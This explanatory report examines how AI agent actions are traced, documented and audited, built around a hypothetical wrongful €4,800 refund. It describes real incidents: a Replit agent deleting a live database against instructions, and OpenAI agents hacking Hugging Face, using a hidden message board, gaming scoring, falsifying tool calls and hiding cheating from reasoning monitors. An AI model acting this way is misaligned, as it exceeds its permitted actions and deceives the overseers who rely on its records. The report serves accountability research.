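Suppose the agent pays out twenty wrongful refunds in separate runs, and the sampler independently keeps each run's trace with a 5% chance. On average it keeps one trace, but the chance that it keeps none is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The agent would have to pay out 59 wrongful refunds for the chance of keeping at least one trace to reach 95%.

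A sample this small also gives a poor estimate of how many wrongful refunds there were. One surviving trace would suggest about twenty, since each trace in the sample stands for twenty runs. But the chance of exactly one surviving is about 20% whether there were five wrongful refunds or fifty, so the regulator would know that something had gone wrong but not whether it was isolated.

Instead of sampling at random, the shop could try to keep every trace that contains a refund. But many samplers decide at the start of a run, before the agent has chosen any tool. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that may matter for sampling, which libraries should therefore supply as soon as a span opens. For a tool span, the only field on the list is the operation's name, which is `execute_tool` for both a refund and a weather lookup.

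Other samplers decide whether to keep a trace after the run has finished. They could keep every trace with an `issue_refund` span, but this requires holding all traces until then. A rule that keeps only refunds above €1,000 would also need the amount, which a standard trace includes only if the operator has turned on an opt-in field. Operators often configure such samplers to keep errors and unusually slow runs. Neither rule would keep the €4,800 refund, because it finished in under half a second without an error.

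### Storing the content somewhere else

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. The second is to record it on the spans, which suits cases such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met by the storage. The third, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, is to store the content separately and put a reference to it on the span. The shop's engineers could then work with the short version of the refund span, while a smaller group with permission could open the conversation.

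A library can support this with a hook, a point where it passes data to code the operator supplies. For a model call, the hook receives the instructions, the input and output messages, and the span they belong to. OpenTelemetry recommends that the library call the hook regardless of the sampling decision, and that the hook work independently of the settings for recording content on spans.

This separates the engineers' records from the investigators'. The shop could discard 95% of its traces and still keep every conversation. Those conversations would include the €4,800 figure, because the model's output message contains the arguments of the tool call it requested. They would usually include the tool's result too, because the software passes it back to the model in the next call, but the result could be missing if the run stopped straight after the refund.

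The conventions already allow for a fairly full record of what a model read and wrote, so a regulator who wanted one would not have to wait for a new format. But libraries do not have to offer the hook for storing this data externally, and the operator has to write or install the code that saves it. The section on external storage also still has a note to document a common way of recording references to the stored data. Until the project settles this, each company can link a span to its stored conversation in its own way, and an investigator would have to ask each company how it does so.

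The hook's code can also change the messages, for example to remove a bank account number. If the library then records those messages on the span, it should record the changed version. This is sensible for privacy, but the recorded text may then differ from the text the model read. An investigator would want to see the code that made the changes as well as its output.

### A convention that keeps changing

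OpenTelemetry formed a group on generative AI in April 2024 to standardise the tracing of calls to language models, according to Greptime (2026), a blog post from a database company. OpenTelemetry's *Releases* lists the resulting conventions for "GenAI clients" as a new component. The group later took on agents, tools and the capture of content. Version 1.39.0 added MCP spans, and version 1.40.0 added retrieval spans and the field for an agent's version.

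These dates affect what an investigator can expect to find. A library that followed v1.39.0 had no standard place to record the agent's version, however diligent the operator was. Even a recent trace may lack the newer fields if its library still emits v1.36.0 or earlier by default.

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry's v1.42.0 release moved the generative AI conventions from the project's main collection to their own repository so that they could develop at their own pace. The old page, *Moved*, now contains only a notice with a link. The new repository already had 123 open issues in late May. According to Wang, the conventions were still in development and unreleased on 21 August 2026.

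A copy of the front page of OpenTelemetry's repository has "TODO" where the schema URL should be. A schema URL is an address that software can attach to its telemetry to identify the version of the conventions it used. Without one, an investigator who receives a trace has to infer the version from the field names.

A regulator who wanted to require these conventions could therefore cite a numbered release up to v1.41.1, which is fixed, but the project no longer maintains the conventions there. The maintained text had no version number to cite as of August, and its field names could still change. Wang advises companies to treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and to test them against the software that reads them. A regulator could similarly ask a company for a dated list of the fields its agents emit.

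### Proposals for guardrail and approval records

Several people have tried to add the missing fields. Most of their proposals concern guardrails, which are software checks on an agent's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block an action.

In May 2026 a contributor to the project, eeee2345, in *OTEP*, proposed five attributes for the outcome of such a check:

- the rule that matched
- the set of rules it came from, with its version
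- the severity of the match
- the action taken, which could be "allow", "block", "warn" or "ask"
- an optional identifier for linking related records

The value "ask" was meant for cases where a person has to approve the action. If the shop had a rule that sent refunds above €1,000 to a manager, the trace of the €4,800 refund would contain that rule, its version and the word "ask". This would partly record the policy in force, but it would not show who answered, what they answered, or whether anyone answered before the money went out.

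The proposal closed for procedural reasons on the day it opened. A project member explained that the project did not generally use that process for semantic conventions and suggested continuing in the new repository, and eeee2345 agreed. The discussion there has its own issue, and a separate issue covers approval of MCP tools. Another reviewer had asked eeee2345 to remove the names of existing products from the text so that no single set of rules would look favored.

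In *Proposal*, another contributor, slovingu8688-beep, had earlier suggested an event to record actions that an agent evaluated but deliberately did not carry out. The shop could use it to show that its agent had considered forty large refunds and turned down thirty-nine. Ordinary traces record such refusals poorly, because a tool that never ran leaves no tool span. The proposal cites the traceability requirements of Article 12, although that article does not expressly require a record of refusals. The project had labelled the proposal as needing triage and as outside the area where its general approvers felt able to approve changes.

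The conventions have a standard event for evaluation results. It can hold the score, label and explanation that a grading program gives a model's answer for qualities such as relevance or correctness. A developer could use this event to record that an automatic grader rated the agent's reply to a customer as relevant, but would have to invent a field to record that a manager had approved a refund.

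Some vendors have added their own spans for guardrail checks. The one in Microsoft's version of the OpenTelemetry tools should sit beneath the operation it protects. In the refund's trace, it would appear as a child of `execute_tool issue_refund`, making clear which action the check applied to. OpenInference, a rival set of conventions, has a guardrail type among its ten kinds of span, according to *GenAI Observability · Reference*. Neither span by itself records human approval, and an investigator comparing traces from two companies that use different formats would have to know both.

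Vendors also differ on content. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that sits between a company's software and the models it uses. Its guides describe an "Exclude Request Data" option, which removes inputs and outputs from the spans the gateway exports. This implies that the gateway otherwise includes them, which would be the opposite of OpenTelemetry's default. If the model call went through this gateway, a shop might have the €4,800 on file without anyone having decided to record it.

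TrueFoundry's separate software for running agents produces events for approvals as well as model messages and tool responses. Wang does not claim that this software follows OpenTelemetry's latest conventions, and suggests using shared identifiers to match its events to the gateway's traces. If the shop used both products, a record of the manager's approval might well exist, but a regulator who asked only for the OpenTelemetry trace could miss it.

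## What do model cards and other documentation templates disclose?

A trace of the furniture shop's €4,800 refund would normally identify the model used to decide on it, but not what the developer designed that model to do or what kinds of mistakes it tended to make. An investigator would have to look for that in the model's documentation. Much model documentation is thin, and most of it describes a model on its own, without the tools and permissions that a company adds to make an agent.

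### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition software made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the documentation for such products gave buyers little warning. The proposed card has nine sections:

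- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors that may affect performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each factor
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses were central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for different groups, and for combinations of groups, such as older men, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. One of their sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

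Their other sample card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. The fifth version's results alone would mislead a reader about the first, so Mitchell and colleagues recommended updating the card with each release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that templates were unlikely to become strict enough in the near future to prevent misleading claims. It therefore suggested supplementing cards with other measures, such as outside audits.

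### Which headings developers filled in

The model-sharing platform Hugging Face turned the model card into something close to a form, a text file with suggested headings kept in the model's repository. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the platform as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

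| Section | Share of all cards that had it | Share among the top 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the most downloaded models, fewer than half of the cards had a section on evaluation. Those sections tended to give overall scores rather than the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Among the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. Such disclaimers often warned readers not to use the model in a live product or for medical diagnosis.

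Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that appeared to come straight from an automated model-building tool. As with traces, a field is much more likely to contain something if software fills it in by default.

A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the study wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending only about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. Developers therefore had some incentive to write cards, but many still did not. However, 40 minutes is only enough to summarise what people already know about a model. A developer that had never tested its model on different groups would need far longer to run those tests and report the results.

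### What companies disclose now

The large AI laboratories now publish "system cards", which can run to more than a hundred pages and report tests for dangerous capabilities, misuse and undesirable behaviour. Despite the name, a system card usually describes a model and some of its safeguards, and only occasionally covers a particular agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected the public information about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. It names four with an agent-specific system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because the paper elsewhere counts only two, and its entry for Claude Code points to a section on misuse in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code can run on.

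The index has eight safety fields for each agent, on matters such as outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 fields across all agents, 135 had no public information. Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks such as sales and customer support, had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. The shop's refund agent would probably be an enterprise agent.

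Staufer and colleagues also looked at what users can see of an agent's actions. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six summarized their reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public documents whether anyone could monitor individual runs. A company may keep thorough logs without mentioning them publicly. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

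The developers of the underlying models vary even more in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because only nine indicators stayed the same and some became stricter. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

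On average, developers met 27% of the indicators on the data, computing power and other resources behind their models, 46% of those on the models themselves, and 49% of those on the models' use after release. Only one of the 100 indicators mentions agents, and it covers the agent protocols a model supports. None covers which tools a company's own agent can call or which actions need a person's approval. A developer could therefore score very well and still disclose little that would help someone investigate an agent.

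### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Regulators can obtain documentation that companies do not publish. The AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models, except open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that indicates who should receive each item.

| Recipient | What they receive | When |
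|---|---|---|
| AI Office | All the items, including details of the training process, computing power and energy use | On request |
| National authorities | The items they need for their supervisory work | On request, through the AI Office |
| Companies that build on the model | Items such as acceptable uses, input and output formats, the licence, ways to connect the model to other software, and the origins of the training data | Routinely, with more on request |
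| The public | Nothing automatically, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing some items | At the developer's choice |

Developers must separately publish a summary of the content they used for training. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on their index than those that did not, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

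This arrangement lets a regulator see details that a developer would not publish. The code also commits developers to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, which would help an investigation that starts late.

The form is less useful for investigating an agent. It covers which kinds of system a model suits and how the model can technically be connected to other software, but not the connections a customer later makes. From the form, the AI Office could learn how much energy it took to train the shop's model, but not that the shop's agent can pay out €4,800. The AI Act does require documentation of a whole system if it is high-risk, but a refund agent probably isn't.

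### NIST's draft templates

The American draft, NIST AI 300-1, covers documentation for the public. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that NIST will submit the final text to the US committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. If the text becomes an international standard, companies' use of it will still be voluntary. NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that it said might be final.

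The template for models has eight main fields. Only the "identifying descriptors" are required, and they must be enough for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one in the document. The governance field is recommended, and the other six are optional: intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, and maintenance and monitoring. A developer could therefore conform to the template with a document that identifies the model but contains no test results.

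The template is stricter about where information goes. A developer who publishes test results must put them in the evaluation field. This makes documents easier to compare and easier for software to search, but it doesn't oblige anyone to disclose more.

Organisations can extend the template with a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. The draft includes a default profile for models, which recommends publishing evaluation results, references to the training data, and a description of how the developer monitors the model. Information about third-party evaluation remains optional. The profile recommends a risk analysis only if someone has already publicly traced negative impacts to the model or a similar one. A developer can claim conformity with either the bare template or a profile, so a buyer should ask which one.

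Amironesei and Dunietz expect companies' internal documentation to be more thorough than the public version, and advise leaving proprietary information out of the public one. A regulator with the power to ask for the internal documents should therefore do so. It should also ask early, because their draft recommends up-to-date documentation for the latest version of a model but leaves each organisation to consider whether to keep older documents.

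NIST's 2026 draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a guardrail classifier that checks the model's output. The original topic included whole systems as a possibility, but NIST proposed narrowing it, according to a footnote in its *Extended Outline* (2025). In the 2026 draft, NIST explains that practices for documenting systems are less mature and that it found no principled way to include some components and leave out others.

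These reasons have some force, because the shop's agent might depend on a search index, a payment service and several filters as well as a model, and the shop could change any of them from week to week. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the exclusion. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact. It also pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems.

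An agent shows the problem clearly, because the parts outside the model decide much of what it can do. The templates have no dedicated field for three of them:

- **Tool schemas** are machine-readable descriptions of the tools, with the arguments each one accepts. The schema for `issue_refund` might limit the amount to €500, or set no limit.
- **Approval gates** hold an action until a person agrees to it.
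- **Execution policies** are rules that decide whether an action the model requests takes effect. The shop's policy might block a second refund for the same order.

Zhao proposed to NIST in September 2026 that developers document tool schemas alongside the model, with matching versions. Zhao also suggested that the documentation should state what decides whether an action the model produces takes effect.

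The draft allows these disclosures. A company may add its own fields, and a trade association could write a profile for models in agents that move money. Without a widely used profile, though, companies that chose to describe their approval gates would each do so differently.

### Why investigators need both a card and a trace

Suppose the shop limited refunds to €500 until 9 March and then removed the limit. The agent could not have paid the €4,800 refund before the change, but paid it three days later. The model and its card stayed the same throughout, so nobody could learn about the change from the model's documentation, however thorough the developer had been.

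A full description of the agent would help, but it would not record what the agent did. In one variant of Zhao's case of the emailed attachment, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent could email any domain and that the firm had set up an approval step, but not whether a person approved the emails sent in March. Someone might have switched the step off, or a fault might have let a message bypass it.

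It may not be obvious which model card applies to an agent. Nine of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues let customers choose among models from different providers, and HubSpot's agents select among OpenAI's models automatically. An investigator would need the trace to find out which model the agent had used. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers risk "false assurance from model-only documentation", because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools and on how much it is allowed to do on its own.

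A trace can be just as hard to interpret without a card. The sample card for the toxicity classifier says that its developer did not intend it for fully automated moderation. If a website's agent deleted comments based only on the classifier's scores, each trace might look normal. An investigator would need the card to discover that the developer had advised against this use.

Model cards can also help show whether a mistake is part of a pattern. If a recruitment agent wrongly rejects an older applicant, the trace of that run cannot show whether the model makes this mistake more often with older people, but test results broken down by age in a model card might. An investigator could try to find such a pattern in thousands of traces, but only if the traces included the applicants' ages and some way to tell which rejections were wrong.

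For the €4,800 refund, the two kinds of record would cover these questions:

| Question | Model card | OpenTelemetry trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer design the model to do? | Often | No |
| How did the model perform in tests? | Sometimes | No |
| Which model answered? | No | Usually |
| Did the refund tool run? | No | Yes |
| How much did the agent try to refund? | No | If the operator turned on content capture |
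| Did the tool have a limit? | No | Possibly, in the tool definitions |
| Did a manager approve the refund? | No | No standard field |

The last row is the most worrying because a company could follow both formats and still have no standard record of whether its agent needed permission or received it.

An investigator has to match a card to a trace to use them together. The identifying information that NIST's template requires helps, because the trace should also identify the model. Zhao sets a higher standard for claiming that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. The record of the run must identify the model, the tool schemas and each control, and all of them must match the versions in force at the time.

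OpenTelemetry's field for the agent's version could help show which tools and rules an agent had when a trace was recorded, provided the shop running the agent changes the version number whenever it changes a tool or a rule and keeps a description of every version. If the shop overwrote its settings in April, a trace from March might still contain "version 14", but nobody could look up whether that version had a refund limit.

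## How much of an agent's decision can be reconstructed from its trace?

An investigator depends on the trace to find out what an agent did on a particular day, even with a good model card. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tries to measure how much of a decision a trace preserves, using one example from each of six common formats. All six examples showed the agent's action, but none showed the model's reasoning. Whether they showed the policy that applied or what the agent was allowed to do varied by format.

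### Seven properties and four grades

The pilot divides a decision into seven properties. For the furniture shop's €4,800 refund, they would be roughly:

- **inputs**: the complaint and anything else the agent received
- **policy basis**: the refund rule that the agent or its software applied
- **operator identity**: who was operating the agent
- **authorization envelope**: the limits on what the agent could do, such as a €500 cap
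- **reasoning trace**: the model's deliberation before it chose the refund
- **output action**: the call to the refund tool
- **post-condition state**: what changed afterwards, such as the customer's balance

Solozobov's own software, *Decision Trace Reconstructor* (2026), does the grading. It breaks a trace into fragments, such as messages, tool calls and changes of state, and puts them in order. It then links each action to the prompt or plan that led to it, marks the boundaries between decisions, and looks for fragments that could fill each of the seven properties.

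A property is graded "fully fillable" if the trace contains a complete fragment of the right kind, "partially fillable" if the evidence is split or incomplete, and "structurally unfillable" if the trace has no fragment of that kind. It is graded "opaque" if the evidence exists in principle but outsiders cannot inspect it.

These grades measure only whether evidence is present, not whether it is true. If the shop's model had invented a manager's approval and written it into the tool call, the software could not have detected the fabrication.

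### What the six examples contained

Three of the formats come from companies' own tools for building agents: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, Anthropic's tool use and OpenAI's Agents SDK. LangSmith is a monitoring product for developers. The OpenTelemetry column also covers Google's Vertex agent service, which exports traces in that format. The last column covers messages between an agent and its tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

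| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | Missing | Full | Missing | Missing |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing |
| Authorization envelope | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Full |
| Reasoning trace | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
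| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Post-condition state | Full | Missing | Full | Full | Missing | Partial |
| **Points out of 7** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **6** | **3** | **3** |
| **Score** | **85.7%** | **71.4%** | **71.4%** | **85.7%** | **42.9%** | **42.9%** |

A full property counts as 1, a partial one as 0.5, and a missing or opaque one as 0. The score is the total divided by seven. MCP, for example, has two full properties and two partial ones, so it scores 3/7, or 42.9%. The published scores all match the grades. No format could score above 85.7% without exposing the model's reasoning.

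Examples with the same score can differ in ways that would matter to an investigator. OpenTelemetry and MCP both scored 42.9%, but only the OpenTelemetry example identified the operator, and only the MCP example included what the agent was allowed to do. The MCP example would be more useful for determining whether the shop's agent had exceeded its refund limit.

The biggest weakness is the examples. Each format has only one, a short, hand-made trace with invented identifiers and times, designed to show that Solozobov's software can read the format. The Bedrock example got full marks for policy because it includes a guardrail step that names a policy, "refund-policy-v3". Solozobov acknowledges that the grade would have been "missing" if the example had left the policy out. Bedrock's score would then have fallen to 71.4%, so one choice by whoever wrote the example could move a format down a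 tier.

Solozobov also devised the schema and was the only person to classify the results. Solozobov's own record format, included for comparison, scored 85.7%, as high as any of the six. The grades may still be correct, but it would be a mistake to choose a vendor based on them, and Solozobov does not present them as a ranking. A planned follow-up would have two people grade 20 to 50 real traces per format.

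The gaps in the OpenTelemetry column are easier to believe because the OpenTelemetry conventions have no dedicated fields for the policy in force or the agent's permissions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar pattern in the agent materials it reviewed. A tool history could show that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the message. Such a history may still contain everything needed by someone who only wants to reproduce a fault.

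### Whether the OpenTelemetry example used default settings

OpenTelemetry leaves out messages, tool arguments and tool results unless the operator turns them on. Solozobov does not state whether these fields were on in the example. The full grade for inputs suggests that at least some were. The missing grade for the post-condition state is weak evidence that tool results were off, since a result might have shown what changed. But the software looks for a recorded change of state and may not count a tool result as one.

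If the inputs came from opt-in fields, default settings would remove them, leaving 2 points out of 7, or 28.6%. A refund without an amount is arguably only a partial record of the action, which would lower the score further to 1.5 out of 7, or 21.4%, half the published figure. An operator could raise the score by adding custom attributes for the policy and the agent's permissions.

Many real traces may fall between these settings. AAIF's *Agent Observability*, a guide for developers, gives a sample span for a search of GitHub issues. A redaction notice replaces the arguments, but a short summary of the result remains: "10 issues returned, 3 open". An investigator would know that the agent had searched and roughly what came back, but not what it had searched for.

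In July 2026, Solozobov's *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* extended the method to tests of agent safety. It scored four superficially equivalent inputs on twelve fields of evidence. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, or the equivalent of 5.5 to 10 fields. The same headline result from a safety test could therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

None of the traces met the conditions for a replay, in which an investigator reruns a decision with one thing changed. In the refund case, an investigator could give the agent the same complaint with a €500 limit in place and see whether it still tried to pay €4,800. A replay would be one of the better ways to find out what caused the decision. However, the study is small, with real test data from only one evaluation tool, and it specified how to carry out replays but did not run any.

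### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an AI coding assistant on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov reconstructed the event from an entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents. The reconstruction has four fragments: the user's prompt, the model's hidden deliberation, the command that deleted the database, and the deletion itself.

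The same software scored this reconstruction at 42.9%. It rated the operator's identity and the action as full, the inputs and the result as partial, the policy and the authorization as missing, and the reasoning as opaque. The score reflects only what an outsider could learn from the public record, and Replit's own logs may have been much more detailed. The times in the reconstruction are placeholders, so only the order of events is meaningful.

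The "missing" grades also understate what the public knew. The user's explicit instructions forbade the change, which partly answers the question about authority. But they don't show why the agent was still able to make it. Its credentials might have allowed it to delete anything, a check might have failed, or someone might have confirmed the command.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a coding agent deletes a live database. The paper argues that an investigation has to determine which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it, and whether a person approved it. A default OpenTelemetry trace of such an event would usually identify the tool, but not the guardrail or the approver.

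### What METR's investigators received

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had far better records. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The main data they received were about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

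The message board and the transcripts were much more useful together. The board showed what the agents had sent one another, and the transcripts showed which agent had written or read a message and what it did next. From both, METR established the order of the main events and found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also trace work passed between agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originally came from a single coordinating agent.

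METR notes that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Even if a log accurately recorded that an agent was acting on an assignment, an investigator would still have to establish whether any person had authorised it.

These chains would have been hard to recover without the transcripts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) tested a fallback for when logs are missing or detached. An auditor with a suitable registry could still identify which agent had produced each part of a joint output. But the method did not reveal which agents had communicated with each other, and it could not help the auditor check their actions against a policy.

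The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. An ordinary trace normally includes these, and even a sparse OpenTelemetry trace could have supplied them. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing times within the limits on time and computing power, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

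Recording everything made evidence easier to collect but also left the investigators with too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, with roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, and in one case left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but was not confident it would have caught a lie.

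The investigators could not establish why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not test how the main model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. The transcripts had gaps, and more than 7% of them contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

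OpenAI's agreement with the investigators further limited them to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said they did.

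On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice for more data. The extra data mattered because OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. The later set of 1,196 came from a simple search for agents that had used the board at all.

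### Is written reasoning evidence?

The agents' reasoning was the most useful evidence of their motives. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but many still spent days on elaborate schemes to fool the scoring. Their reasoning showed that they did this because they wrongly believed a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. An investigator who saw only their actions might well have guessed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

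A model writes this reasoning, often called a chain of thought, as it works towards an action. It produces the reasoning in the same way as its other text, so the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the result. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Another commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* warned that if developers penalise signs of cheating in the reasoning while still rewarding completed tasks, a model does best by cheating and hiding it.

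An investigator who looked for cheating only in the reasoning of a model trained this way might find less of it, even if the model cheated as often as before. If they didn't know about the penalty, they could easily conclude that the agent had improved. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail to detect that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test, according to a 2025 paper by Li and Siegel that Solozobov cites.

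An admission in a model's reasoning is much better evidence than the absence of one. If a shop's model wrote that it knew about a €500 limit and would ignore it, and the tool call then went through for €4,800, the reasoning and the tool call would support each other. If the reasoning never mentioned a limit, the model might not have known about it, or might have known and not written it down. An investigator would have to check whether the limit was in the text the model received.

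Even with these problems, reasoning can improve oversight. Solozobov also cites a 2025 finding by Guan and colleagues that monitoring a model's reasoning works better in practical settings than monitoring its actions alone. OpenAI seems to agree. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now examines its agents' reasoning much more closely, and its technical report includes plans for more of this monitoring.

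The index by Staufer and colleagues found that people outside the developer often see much less. Even the record that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed for disputes leaves out the model's reasoning. They exclude it because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. They instead record the action the model proposed, so an investigator would see the €4,800 request but not the reason for it.

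After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let the public see less of the model's reasoning than investigators had seen. The investigators had access to the raw reasoning and quoted more than 100 passages in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI's own report has essentially no verbatim reasoning, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on it. A regulator investigating the shop's refund might similarly find that the shop had never received the model's reasoning, and would then have to ask the developer whether it still had a copy.

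A summary is a weaker substitute for the transcript than it may appear, because it adds another model's judgement. In METR's investigation, one agent submitted a malicious code change with an innocuous description. The model-written summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had received approval for the change, though that approval had come from the other agents on the message board.

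## Can an auditor rely on a log that the audited company writes?

A trace could get full marks on all seven of Solozobov's properties and still be false or leave out whole actions, because the company under audit usually controls the software that writes it. Accountants have long had the same problem with their clients' books. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI systems, classifies agent logs as what auditors call "information produced by the entity" and says auditors should test them for integrity and completeness.

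A log has integrity if nobody altered its entries after the software wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. Companies can demonstrate integrity fairly easily with cryptography, but a log with integrity may still omit the action an investigator is looking for.

### What a hash chain exposes

A hash function turns any data into a short string called a hash. Changing a single digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

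Suppose the furniture shop's agent pays three refunds. The log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
entry   contents             previous hash   own hash
1       refund EUR 48        (start)         a71c
2       refund EUR 4,800     a71c            5e09
3       refund EUR 60        5e09            c2f4
```

The hash `5e09` is computed from `a71c` and the contents of entry 2. If someone changes €4,800 to €480, anyone who recomputes the hash will get a different result. If the forger then replaced `5e09` with the new hash, the link from entry 3 would break, so the forger would have to redo entry 3 as well.

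Anyone who can write to the log could do this in a fraction of a second. Digital signatures make it harder for intruders. The shop's software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the rewritten entries, but the shop can. To catch the shop, an outsider needs a hash from before the change. If a regulator received `c2f4` in March and the shop altered any of the three entries in April, the final hash would no longer match.

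| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with the shop's signatures | Signed chain, and a regulator has `c2f4` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes only entry 2 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| An intruder without the key rewrites entries 2 and 3 | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The shop rewrites entries 2 and 3 | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
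| The software records €480 when the agent pays €4,800 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The software never records a fourth refund | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. It also missed every fork, in which a company keeps two consistent histories and shows them to different people. Their full system, which publishes a hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain, caught all of these. With batches of 100, they estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. Companies that agree in advance on a timestamping service could avoid the blockchain.

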